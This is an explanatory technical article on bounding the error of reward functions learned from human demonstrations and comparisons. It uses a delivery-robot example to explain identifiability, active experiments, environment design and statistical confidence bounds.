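# Bounding the error in a learned human reward function through experiments run during learning

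## What is being bounded: true rewards, learned rewards and experiments

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person values from what that person does or says. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and it is almost never exactly right. Bounding its error means proving, under listed assumptions, that the estimate lies within a stated distance of the person's real values with a stated probability. That distance depends a good deal on which tasks or questions the system gives the person while it is learning.

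### States, actions, policies and regret

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some state and an agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the reward function gives a number for the step. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random with fixed odds. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. The discounted rewards along a path add up to its return, and J(π) stands for the average return of a policy π. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note in setting out these definitions, at least one optimal policy always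 exists. Write π* for it. The regret of any other policy is the amount by which it falls short:

regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

The value of J depends on which reward function is used to compute it. The true reward scores outcomes as the person values them, and nobody observes it directly. The learned reward is the system's estimate of the true reward. The system derives its policy from the learned reward, but regret is measured in true reward.

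A delivery robot will serve as the running example. It carries parcels along busy pavements, and it can often choose between a direct route that passes close by a pedestrian and a longer route that does not. The person it works for dislikes delay and dislikes close passes. Let θ be the number of minutes of delay this person would accept to avoid one close pass. The robot's designers know only that θ lies between 0 and 10. If a minute of delay costs one unit of reward, then

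true reward of a trip = −(minutes of delay) − θ × (number of close passes).

Suppose the true value of θ is 6 and a 4-minute detour is available. The detour earns −4 and the direct route earns −6, so a policy that takes the direct route has a regret of 2 on that trip. A robot that has learned a value of 3 would take the direct route, but one that has learned a value of 5 would take the detour, even though its estimate is also wrong.

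### Why the reward has to come from people

The most direct way to automate a task is to write the policy, or the steps to follow, by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that it is often easier to state the objective as a reward function and leave the steps to reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for a high-reward policy by trial and error. This works well in chess, where the reward is obvious (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table.

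According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), part of the trouble is that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. Few people could state their own θ, but most could choose between two routes on a map. The paper's research plan assumes more generally that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, though it concedes exceptions such as questions with a yes-or-no answer. Hand-written measures also have a poor record once a system optimises them. For example, the standard automatic scores for translation and image quality yield degenerate results under direct optimisation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) draws on work that treats even a written reward function as only one more piece of evidence about the reward its writer intended.

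Formal study of the problem goes back about 25 years, to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which showed how to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) let the learner choose the situations in which it asked the demonstrator what to do, and *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) gave another algorithm for such queries. Learning from comparisons reached a large scale with language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, single out InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, as the landmark.

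### Demonstrations, comparisons and the noisy-rational model

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by steering the robot across town. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward that would explain the steering. In a comparison, the person sees two outcomes and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, uses comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. The language model is then trained to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

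Neither kind of data contains the reward itself. Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* makes this its starting point for asking which methods deserve trust: since reward functions are not directly observable in any type of data, every method has to assume something about how a person with a given reward behaves or answers. That assumption is the human model. The commonest one is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose what is better for them and choose worse options less often the worse they are. For a choice c from a set of options, with r the reward,

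P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over all options c′).

The number β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random. In the limit of infinite β the person always picks the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of data, such as switching a robot off. Only the set of options changes, from the two outcomes on display in a comparison to every path the person could have taken in a demonstration. When the learner treats a demonstration one action at a time, as Lopes and colleagues do, Q*(s, a) replaces r in the formula. Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

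With only two options the formula depends on nothing but the difference between their rewards, and statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example each question offers a detour of x minutes in place of a direct route with one close pass. The detour is worth −x and the direct route −θ, so

P(person picks the detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − x))).

When x equals θ the answer is a coin toss. When x is far below θ the person nearly always takes the detour.

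Economists derive this formula from a random utility model, in which each option has, besides its reward, a private shock that the person sees and the observer does not. For example, the person may be in a hurry today, or it may be raining. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, and the person takes the option with the highest total of reward and shock. To the observer, the choice probabilities are then exactly those above, with β equal to one over the scale of the shocks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how Rust in 1987 extended McFadden's 1973 work on such single choices to sequences of decisions. Jeon and colleagues instead derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution over the choices of a person who on average settles for something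 a little short of the best.

The two derivations give the same numbers but differ in what the noise means. Economists take it to stand for reasons the observer missed, while most machine learning work treats it as the person's mistakes. A learner can safely average the noise away only under the machine learning interpretation, because under the economists' interpretation some of what it discards is what the person cared about that day.

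Demonstrations also require a learner to assume more than comparisons do. Q* depends on how the world responds to actions and on how the person discounts the future, so a learner must get both right before it can interpret a demonstration; Lopes and colleagues take the transition probabilities as known. The learner must also guess which options the person was choosing from, and may guess wrong. The person has to be fairly good at the task, too. A comparison avoids most of these assumptions because the learner knows both options, but it usually carries less information. In Jeon and colleagues' small grid-world example, one demonstration rules out more rewards than one comparison does.

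### Three parts of the error

The gap between the learned reward and the true one has three sources: ambiguity, too few samples, and misspecification, which means that the human model or the learner's class of reward functions is wrong. Each needs a different remedy. Lopes and colleagues distinguished ambiguity from the uncertainty caused by too few samples, and Skalse and Abate consider ambiguity alongside misspecification.

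**Ambiguity** remains when several rewards fit the data equally well and more of the same data would not distinguish them. The robot faces this problem once β is unknown. Suppose it repeatedly asks about a 3-minute detour, and the person accepts 88 per cent of the time. By the formula above, that frequency determines only the product β(θ − 3), which is about 2. This fits a person with β = 1 and θ = 5, a noisier person with β = 0.5 and θ = 7, and a steadier one with β = 2 and θ = 4. Even a million more answers to the same question would not distinguish the three, but a few dozen answers about a 5-minute detour usually would. The person with θ = 5 would accept the longer detour half the time, the one with θ = 7 about 73 per cent of the time, and the one with θ = 4 about 12 per cent.

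Choosing data better can therefore remove ambiguity that more of the same data would leave. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would single it out. Comparisons can never identify a reward's absolute level, as Liu and colleagues note, because adding the same constant to every outcome leaves all the answers unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless here because the constant doesn't affect the robot's choice of route either. Other ambiguities are more serious, because no behaviour in a single environment can distinguish between the possible rewards, though Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can help.

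**Sampling error** comes from having few or noisy answers. If β is fixed at 1 and a person with θ = 5 answers the 3-minute question ten times, nine acceptances would give an estimate of 5.2. Seven acceptances, which would not be unusual, would give an estimate of about 3.8. More data reduces this error, and well-chosen questions reduce it faster, because an answer the learner could have predicted adds very little information.

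Learners express their remaining uncertainty about the reward in one of two ways. A confidence set is a set of rewards, here a range of values for θ, that the learner builds from the data so that it contains the true reward with a stated probability. A posterior is a probability distribution over rewards given the data. To compute it, the learner starts from a prior distribution and multiplies the weight of each reward by the probability of the person's answers under that reward. Both calculations use the human model, so neither accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong.

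That possibility is called **misspecification**. It can come from human bias, a systematic difference between what a person does or says and what would serve their true reward. Suppose people want to look considerate when a robot asks, so they overstate their patience by 2 minutes. A person with θ = 4 then answers every question, at every x, exactly as an unbiased person with θ = 6 would. The estimate settles on 6, and the confidence set shrinks around 6 until it excludes the true value. Misspecification can also come from the learner's bias, such as a reward class too simple to contain the true reward. The robot uses a single θ for all pedestrians, while the person may mind a close pass by a small child far more than one by an adult. The estimate then depends on which pedestrians happened to appear in the questions.

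More data solves neither problem and only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Better-chosen data can sometimes reveal the error. For example, separate questions about children would soon show that one number is not enough. But no detour question of any length would reveal the constant 2 minutes. To detect that bias, the learner needs a further assumption about it or an outside measurement, such as a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the person's reward and can see how far the answers depart from it. Skalse and Abate cite an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann which implies that the learner cannot avoid this requirement by learning the reward and the bias together from behaviour alone.

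Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of human behaviour tolerate some kinds of misspecification, but that even a mild mistake about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Mistakes about discounting are likely because most algorithms assume that people discount at a constant rate, whereas much behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones.

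### Passive data and chosen experiments

A learner with passive data is limited to whatever behaviour was recorded, though there can be a great deal of it. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps, and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. With that much data, sampling error on common journeys is presumably small, but the trips still contain only choices that were available under existing roads and traffic.

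The same limit would apply to a robot that learned by watching its owner walk to work. The robot would learn nothing about θ from empty streets. If every detour in the neighbourhood takes less than 2 minutes and the owner always takes the detour, the record will fit a θ of 4 about as well as a θ of 9, even after another year of walks.

An experiment is a task or question that the learner chooses and gives to the person in order to learn from the response. The robot can ask about a 5-minute detour even if no such detour exists nearby. Answering takes the person time, so there are far fewer answers than recorded trips. Questions can also introduce a bias that silent observation would not, as when the owner wants to look considerate.

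Lopes and colleagues described the basic loop. The learner computes a posterior over rewards from a small initial demonstration. For each state, it then measures how much the plausible rewards disagree about what the person would do there. It asks about the state with the most disagreement, adds the answer to the data and repeats the process. The learner measures disagreement about actions rather than rewards because uncertainty about the reward doesn't always make a question useful. In a state with only one available action, all rewards lead to the same behaviour, so the answer would add no information. In simulated problems, the method generally needed less data than learning from demonstrations at arbitrary states.

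The paper acknowledges that choosing states well can only fill gaps in the learner's knowledge of what the person would do. Once the learner knows what the person would do in every state, more queries add no information, but several rewards may still fit that behavior. To separate those rewards, the experiment has to change the task.

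## Experiments that change the task a person faces

Inverse reinforcement learning originally studied one person in one environment (everything in a Markov decision process except the reward). In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose a series of environments and observe what the same person does in each. A psychologist does the same when rebuilding a maze between trials with the same mouse.

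### What one environment leaves open

A theorem by Ng and Russell, which Amin and Singh restate, describes exactly which rewards fit a person's behaviour in one environment, provided that the person acts optimally. Suppose there are d states and that arriving in state s earns R(s), so that the reward function is a list R of d numbers. Let P_a be the d × d table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and let P_π be the same table when the person follows policy π. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In symbols V = R + γP_πV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action leads on average to more valuable states than the person's own choice does:

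(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Once the learner knows the environment and has seen the policy, R is the only unknown in this formula. Each row is then a linear inequality in the d rewards, and the reward vectors that satisfy every inequality form a flat-sided region. The all-zero vector always lies in that region because it makes all policies equally good.

In the running example, the region is a range of values for θ. An owner who accepts a 4-minute detour shows that θ is at least 4, so every value from 4 to 10 still fits. If the owner then declines a 7-minute detour on another street, θ is also at most 7. With several environments, the remaining candidate rewards are those that lie in every region.

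In a maze example from Amin and Singh, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. After the experimenter moves the walls, the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays at the square it reaches, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷ (about a fifth) of the reward at x.

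### Harmless and removable ambiguity

No experiment can remove all ambiguity about a person's reward function. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Adding the same constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, gives an equivalent reward. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as superficial, since it does not affect any of the person's choices. Experimental ambiguity exists only because the environments tried so far do not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and it can be removed by trying a suitable new environment.

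Amin and Singh do not require the learner to identify a person whose reward is zero everywhere, because such a person may behave in any way, including like someone with strong preferences.

The unit of measurement matters once the unknown reward has to be compared with something else. The delivery robot has to weigh close passes against minutes, so it matters whether θ is 3 or 6. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) includes this comparison in its model. In each task the person maximises θ + R. Here θ is now a list with one unknown number per state and stays the same in all tasks, while R is a task reward that the learner knows. For a self-driving car, R might reward successful parallel parking and θ might cover courtesy to other road users.

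Two candidates θ and θ′ are then equivalent in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. If the task reward is R = −θ′, a person whose reward is θ′ gets a total reward of zero in every state and is indifferent between all policies. A person whose reward is θ gets θ − θ′, and unless that difference is the same in every state, this person will prefer one policy to another in some environment. Doubling θ therefore changes behaviour, because the task reward does not double with it. In the running example, the task reward is minutes of delay, so θ is also measured in minutes. Amin and colleagues remove the remaining constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero.

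### Binary search with a manipulated task reward

If the learner may choose both the environment and the task reward, a simple procedure identifies θ to any accuracy. Amin and colleagues assume that every entry of θ lies between −1 and 1, and use the same environment throughout. It has a reference state with no exit. In every other state, the person can either stay there forever or move to the reference state. The person starts in one of these other states, chosen at random. Each round then has three steps.

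1. The learner sets a task reward R(s) for each state s, and zero for the reference state.
2. The person demonstrates the best policy. Staying in s earns θ(s) + R(s) at every step and leaving earns zero, so the person stays if θ(s) is above −R(s) and leaves if it is below.
3. For each state, the learner discards the half of the range that contradicts the person's choice. It then sets the next R(s) to minus the midpoint of what is left.

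Every range starts with a width of 2 and halves with each demonstration. After t demonstrations, the midpoint of each range is within 2⁻ᵗ of the truth, so the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to log(1/ε). Ten demonstrations bring the error below 0.001.

The robot can run the same search on its single unknown, θ, by varying the length of the detour. Suppose θ is 6 minutes. The owner accepts a detour of 5 minutes, declines 7.5, declines 6.25 and accepts 5.625, so after four questions θ lies between 5.625 and 6.25. Ten questions with noiseless answers narrow the original 10-minute range to 10/1024 of a minute, about 0.6 seconds. Ten evenly spaced detours fixed in advance would leave a range about 0.9 minutes wide.

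The bound leaves out the number of states, so it understates how much work the search requires of the person. Each demonstration is a whole policy, with a choice in every state. With 100 states, ten demonstrations contain 990 separate choices.

A learner that cannot attach rewards to tasks can get a similar result by changing the environment alone. In Amin and Singh's earlier procedure, the learner first runs a knockout tournament to find the person's best and worst states. In a single experiment, the learner can pair off all the remaining candidates and let the person choose within each pair, so it takes about log₂ d experiments to find the best state and about log₂ d more to find the worst. Then, in each other state s, the learner offers a choice between staying in s for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Binary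 search finds the α at which the person is indifferent, which places s on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The procedure takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments in total.

### When the tasks are not the learner's to choose

A working delivery robot has to make whatever deliveries customers order, so Amin and colleagues also study a setting in which tasks arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the person's regret under that policy exceeds ε, the policy counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best one. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes.

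For this analysis each policy becomes a list x, which records the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state. The policy's value is the dot product (θ + R)·x, which is linear in θ. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (an ellipse in d dimensions) that contains θ, and it always acts as if the centre c were the true θ. After a mistake the learner has two facts to combine. Under the true reward the person's policy x* beats the learner's policy x by more than ε, while under c the learner's policy was at least as good as x*. Subtracting one inequality from the other cancels the task reward and leaves

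(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

So θ lies on a known side of a cut through the centre. The learner discards the other half and computes the smallest ellipsoid containing what remains.

The bound follows from comparing volumes. A standard result from linear programming shows that each such cut multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The volume cannot shrink for ever, because the cuts never remove a reward that is close to θ. Any reward θ′ that a cut removes satisfies (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, and combining this with the inequality above gives (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) > ε. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so θ′ must differ from θ by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. A small box around θ therefore always survives. Comparing its volume with that of the first ellipsoid gives

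number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

or O(d² log(d/ε)). For a robot with separate prices for passing adults, children and cyclists, d is 3. If the rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the robot makes at most about 157 mistakes, however many deliveries it carries out.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Amin and colleagues construct a hostile sequence of tasks in which the right choice each time depends on whether one entry of θ lies above or below the middle of its remaining range. Any learner guesses wrong about half the time, so one pass through all d entries produces about d/2 mistakes and halves every range. The ranges become as narrow as ε after about log(1/ε) passes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least proportional to d log(1/ε), so the ellipsoid algorithm might make roughly d times as many mistakes as necessary.

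A limit on mistakes does not bound the error in the learned reward. If every delivery goes down the same street, the robot soon stops making mistakes and never learns θ more exactly. Amin and colleagues prove that the centre of the ellipsoid is within ε of θ only once no possible task could produce another mistake, and the learner cannot ensure this when someone else picks the tasks. In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed but the learner sets the task rewards. Some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards then identifies θ up to an error that grows as the policies available in the environment become more alike. If all policies spend the same time in the same states, no task reward will reveal anything about θ.

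The person in this model provides a complete policy after each mistake. Amin and colleagues also analyse the more realistic case in which the person demonstrates a single path, starting from the state where the learner went wrong because a new path from the start might never reach that state. One path is only a random sample of the policy's behaviour, so the learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut, and the bound rises to roughly d²/ε². When ε is 0.01, a batch contains thousands of mistakes, far more than most people would be willing to correct.

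### Choosing from the environments available

An experimenter may have only partial control and have to choose from a limited set of environments. Someone who builds mazes, for example, can add walls but cannot make a step to the left carry a mouse to the opposite corner. For this case Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. For each environment in the set, the learner calculates how much of the region of remaining rewards the least informative response would eliminate. It runs the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction, observes the person and repeats. Experiments have diminishing returns, since a given observation never eliminates more when it comes later. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that if the best possible strategy can be sure of eliminating a certain volume in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where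 V is the volume of the region at the start.

They tested the rule in a setting inspired by behavioural psychology, with a simulated agent in place of the mouse. On a 10 × 10 grid, one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could place walls and had to estimate all 100 rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square averaged 0.27 under the greedy rule and 0.97 under the better of two rules that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even in the best result over many mazes and settings. The exact greedy choice was too hard to compute, so the learner compared only ten sampled mazes in each round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. The theoretical guarantee does not strictly cover that shortcut, though the results suggest that it did little harm.

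Volume is a crude measure of what remains to be learned, because it includes uncertainty that affects no decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead. Their learner holds a posterior over rewards and finds, for each environment, the policy with the lowest expected regret under that posterior. The person then demonstrates in the environment where this minimum is largest. Suppose the robot believes that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 7. On a street with a 1-minute detour, the same choice is best for every θ in that range, so expected regret is zero. With a 5.5-minute detour, the better choice has an expected regret of about 0.06, and with a 6-minute detour it has 0.25, the highest possible. The rule therefore picks the midpoint, as binary search would. It also avoids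 impossible tasks, in which every policy does equally badly and regret is zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried the method on a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava, where the learner could add or move obstacles and saw two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes of its own choosing, the learner had located all three goals and the lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no solution, which made their demonstrations useless.

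Their larger experiments used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that learn to move (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). Each method learned from 50 demonstrations. One version of the learner chose its environments from a set of 20, a second drew them at random from the same set, and a third used only the standard environment. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward in ten environments that had no demonstrations. The table gives the true reward these policies earned, with standard errors, scaled so that the expert scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

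| Demonstrations from | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Random environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |

Varying the environment clearly helped on Hopper and probably helped on HalfCheetah. The evidence that choosing environments carefully helps more than varying them at random is weaker. Carefully chosen environments did better in the maze and on Swimmer, but neither lead is much larger than its margin of error, and random environments did slightly better on the other two tasks. Collecting more demonstrations in a single environment did not substitute for variety, since the single-environment learner in the continuous maze did not improve significantly with more demonstrations. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions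 without learning a reward scored 130, though the same approach scored between −14 and 22 elsewhere.

### How many environments are enough

When a person always picks the best action, each choice shows only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others, because a slight preference and a strong one produce the same choice. If the person chooses with some randomness, how often they pick each action also depends on how much better it is than the others, so their choices reveal more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a person who maximises reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying their choices. The resulting behaviour follows the noisy-rational formula with β = 1/λ, except that Q also includes future bonuses.

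Even with exact knowledge of these frequencies, one environment is not enough, and counting unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions the reward consists of nk numbers. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1). That leaves n numbers free, one per state, and Cao and colleagues show that these are the values of the states. For any values v(s) whatever, the reward

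r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The observer cannot tell whether the person likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

A second environment with the same reward but different transition probabilities gives a second formula for r(s, a). Setting the two formulas equal gives nk equations in 2n unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Demonstrations from two people who share a reward but discount the future at different rates can also determine the reward up to a constant. The scale of the reward is determined only because Cao and colleagues assume λ is known.

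Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. The learner arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if that matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of environments, with 18 states and 5 actions, passed the test. So did a pair of 100-square grids that differed in how often moves missed their intended square.

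The test gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes exact data, which no real learner has. Two environments that barely differ may pass, but Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated frequencies can then cause large errors in the learned reward. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test for cases where the learner has only estimated the transition probabilities.

Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result. If part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and everything else, no number of environments will identify the reward. For example, the owner may love sunshine, but no choice of route affects the weather, so the robot cannot infer that preference from the owner's routes. This is harmless as long as the robot cannot affect the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also derive a rank test for whether every reward that fits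 the observed environments would give an optimal policy in a new one. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to act optimally under any other pattern, although the reward itself remained unidentified. Restricting the class of rewards can also help. In a model of a firm's investments, with productivity shocks beyond the firm's control, the reward became identifiable once the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities. A wrong assumption of this kind would, however, bias the learner.

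### When the learner does not know how the world responds

The binary search, the ellipsoid algorithm and the greedy rule all require known transition probabilities. A demonstration is hard to interpret when those probabilities are unknown. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer the treasure but know it is very hard to reach. The paper's learner has to explore the environment, deciding which states to visit and observing the expert's choices along the way.

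The environment stays the same, so the ambiguity of a single environment remains. Lindner and colleagues bound the error in the learner's estimate of which rewards fit the expert. With high probability, every reward that truly fits the expert has a counterpart among the rewards the learner considers possible, and vice versa. "Counterpart" means that a policy optimal for one reward performs within ε of the best policy for the other.

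The derivation starts from the errors in the estimated expert policy and the estimated transition probabilities. In a task of H steps with rewards of at most R_max, each error can distort the reward of an action at step h by at most (H − h)R_max times the size of the error. Both errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. The learner uses these bounds to calculate a margin of error for each state and action, then plans the route through the states that will most reduce the margins that matter for plausible policies. It stops when the total margin from the starting state falls below ε/4. For S states and A actions, it needs at most on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many samples, whereas the binary search needs one more demonstration.

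In simulation, the benefit depended on the environment. On a map with four paths, the method needed about 10,800 samples to reach a loose target, a regret of 40 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. Random exploration needed about 17,800, and a learner that could sample any state without travelling there needed only about 1,900. In small random environments, planned and random exploration did equally well.

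### What the guarantees require

The binary search and the ellipsoid algorithm assume that every choice is correct. If an owner with a θ of 6 declines the first 5-minute detour by mistake, the robot discards every value above 5. Nine correct answers then lead it to a value just below 5, which is off by about 1 minute despite a claimed precision of 0.01 minutes. Handling random mistakes requires repeated questions and a statistical bound, and even these can fail if the person's choices are systematically biased. Cao and colleagues allow for randomness only if it takes one exact form.

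The person's reward must also stay the same from one task to the next. That is plausible for two ordinary streets, but less so once the owner notices that a street is part of an experiment.

Finally, the experiments are limited to tasks that someone can stage. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic that a learner could impose any transition probabilities it likes. A robot company can close a street for an afternoon. It can also ask the owner about imaginary detours at almost no cost, but the answers may not match what the owner would do. Some tasks are too dangerous to stage at all. To observe how much delay the owner would accept to avoid hitting a child, the robot would need a street on which it might hit one, so the learner has to rely on simulators and questions instead.

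## Deriving an error bound from noisy comparisons

A single wrong answer can make the binary search of Amin and colleagues fail, so a learner that receives noisy answers has to use each one to adjust how plausible each reward is, instead of discarding rewards. It then works out how far the most plausible reward could be from the true one.

### From answers to a likelihood

Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear in d known features. An option c has a list of features φ(c), such as its minutes of delay and its number of close passes, and its reward is θ·φ(c), where θ lists the unknown weights. Write z = φ(1) − φ(0) for the difference in features between two options. With the consistency β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

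P(person picks option 1) = μ(θ·z), where μ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

The number θ·z is the log-odds of the choice. Log-odds of 5 mean odds of about 150 to 1. In the running example, the robot already knows the weight on minutes, so θ is a single number and a detour of x minutes has log-odds of θ − x.

For language models, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes the last layer of a pre-trained model and uses the output of the layer below as the features φ. This produces thousands of features. Liu and colleagues give 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

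After n comparisons, the learner scores each candidate θ by its log-likelihood, the log of the probability it assigned to the answers the person gave:

ℓ(θ) = sum over i of [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Here pᵢ = μ(θ·zᵢ), and yᵢ is 1 if the person picked option 1 and 0 otherwise. The estimate θ̂ is the θ with the highest score. For the robot, this is the θ under which the expected number of acceptances equals the actual number.

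### Curvature and the confidence ellipsoid

If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, only values close to θ̂ fit the answers well. The slope of ℓ is the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ, and its rate of change is −H(θ), where

H(θ) = sum over i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

is the information matrix. Each answer adds information only about the combination of weights that its question varied. The amount depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.105 when the log-odds are 2 and about 0.0066 when they are 5. At log-odds of 5 the person picks the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, so the learner could have predicted nearly every answer.

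The error bound follows from comparing the slope at two points. At θ̂ the slope is zero. At the true θ it is a sum of random errors with an average of zero and a covariance of H. Between the two points the slope changes at a rate of about H, so

θ̂ − θ ≈ H⁻¹ × (slope at the true θ).

The error therefore has a covariance of about H⁻¹, and for large n its distribution is close to normal. It follows that, with a probability of about 95 per cent,

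(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ) ≤ q,

where q is 3.84 for one unknown weight, 5.99 for two and 7.81 for three. The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions that many informative questions have tested and long in directions that few have.

With one unknown, the ellipsoid is the interval θ̂ ± 1.96/√H. Suppose that every question offers a detour of exactly θ minutes, the point of indifference. Each answer then adds 0.25 to H, so the half-width is

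1.96 / √(n/4) = 3.92/√n.

With ten noisy answers, the robot can estimate θ to within 1.24 minutes, and with 62, to within half a minute. It would need about 640,000 to match the precision that binary search reaches with ten noiseless answers.

The robot cannot ask at the point of indifference without already knowing θ, so choosing where to ask is a separate problem. Poorly placed questions increase the number of answers needed. If every detour is 2 minutes away from θ, a precision of half a minute takes 147 answers, and if every detour is 5 minutes away, it takes about 2,300.

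### A bound for any number of comparisons

The ellipsoid relies on approximations that may be poor when n is small. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every n. Let L be the greatest length of any feature list, B the greatest length that θ may have, and Σ the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the questions. Then for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

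The size of an error v is given by ‖v‖² = vᵀΣv + λ|v|², C is an unspecified constant, and

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB))

is the least information that any answer could carry. The theorem as printed has LB where this formula has 2LB, but the proof uses 2LB, because two rewards that lie between −LB and LB can differ by that much.

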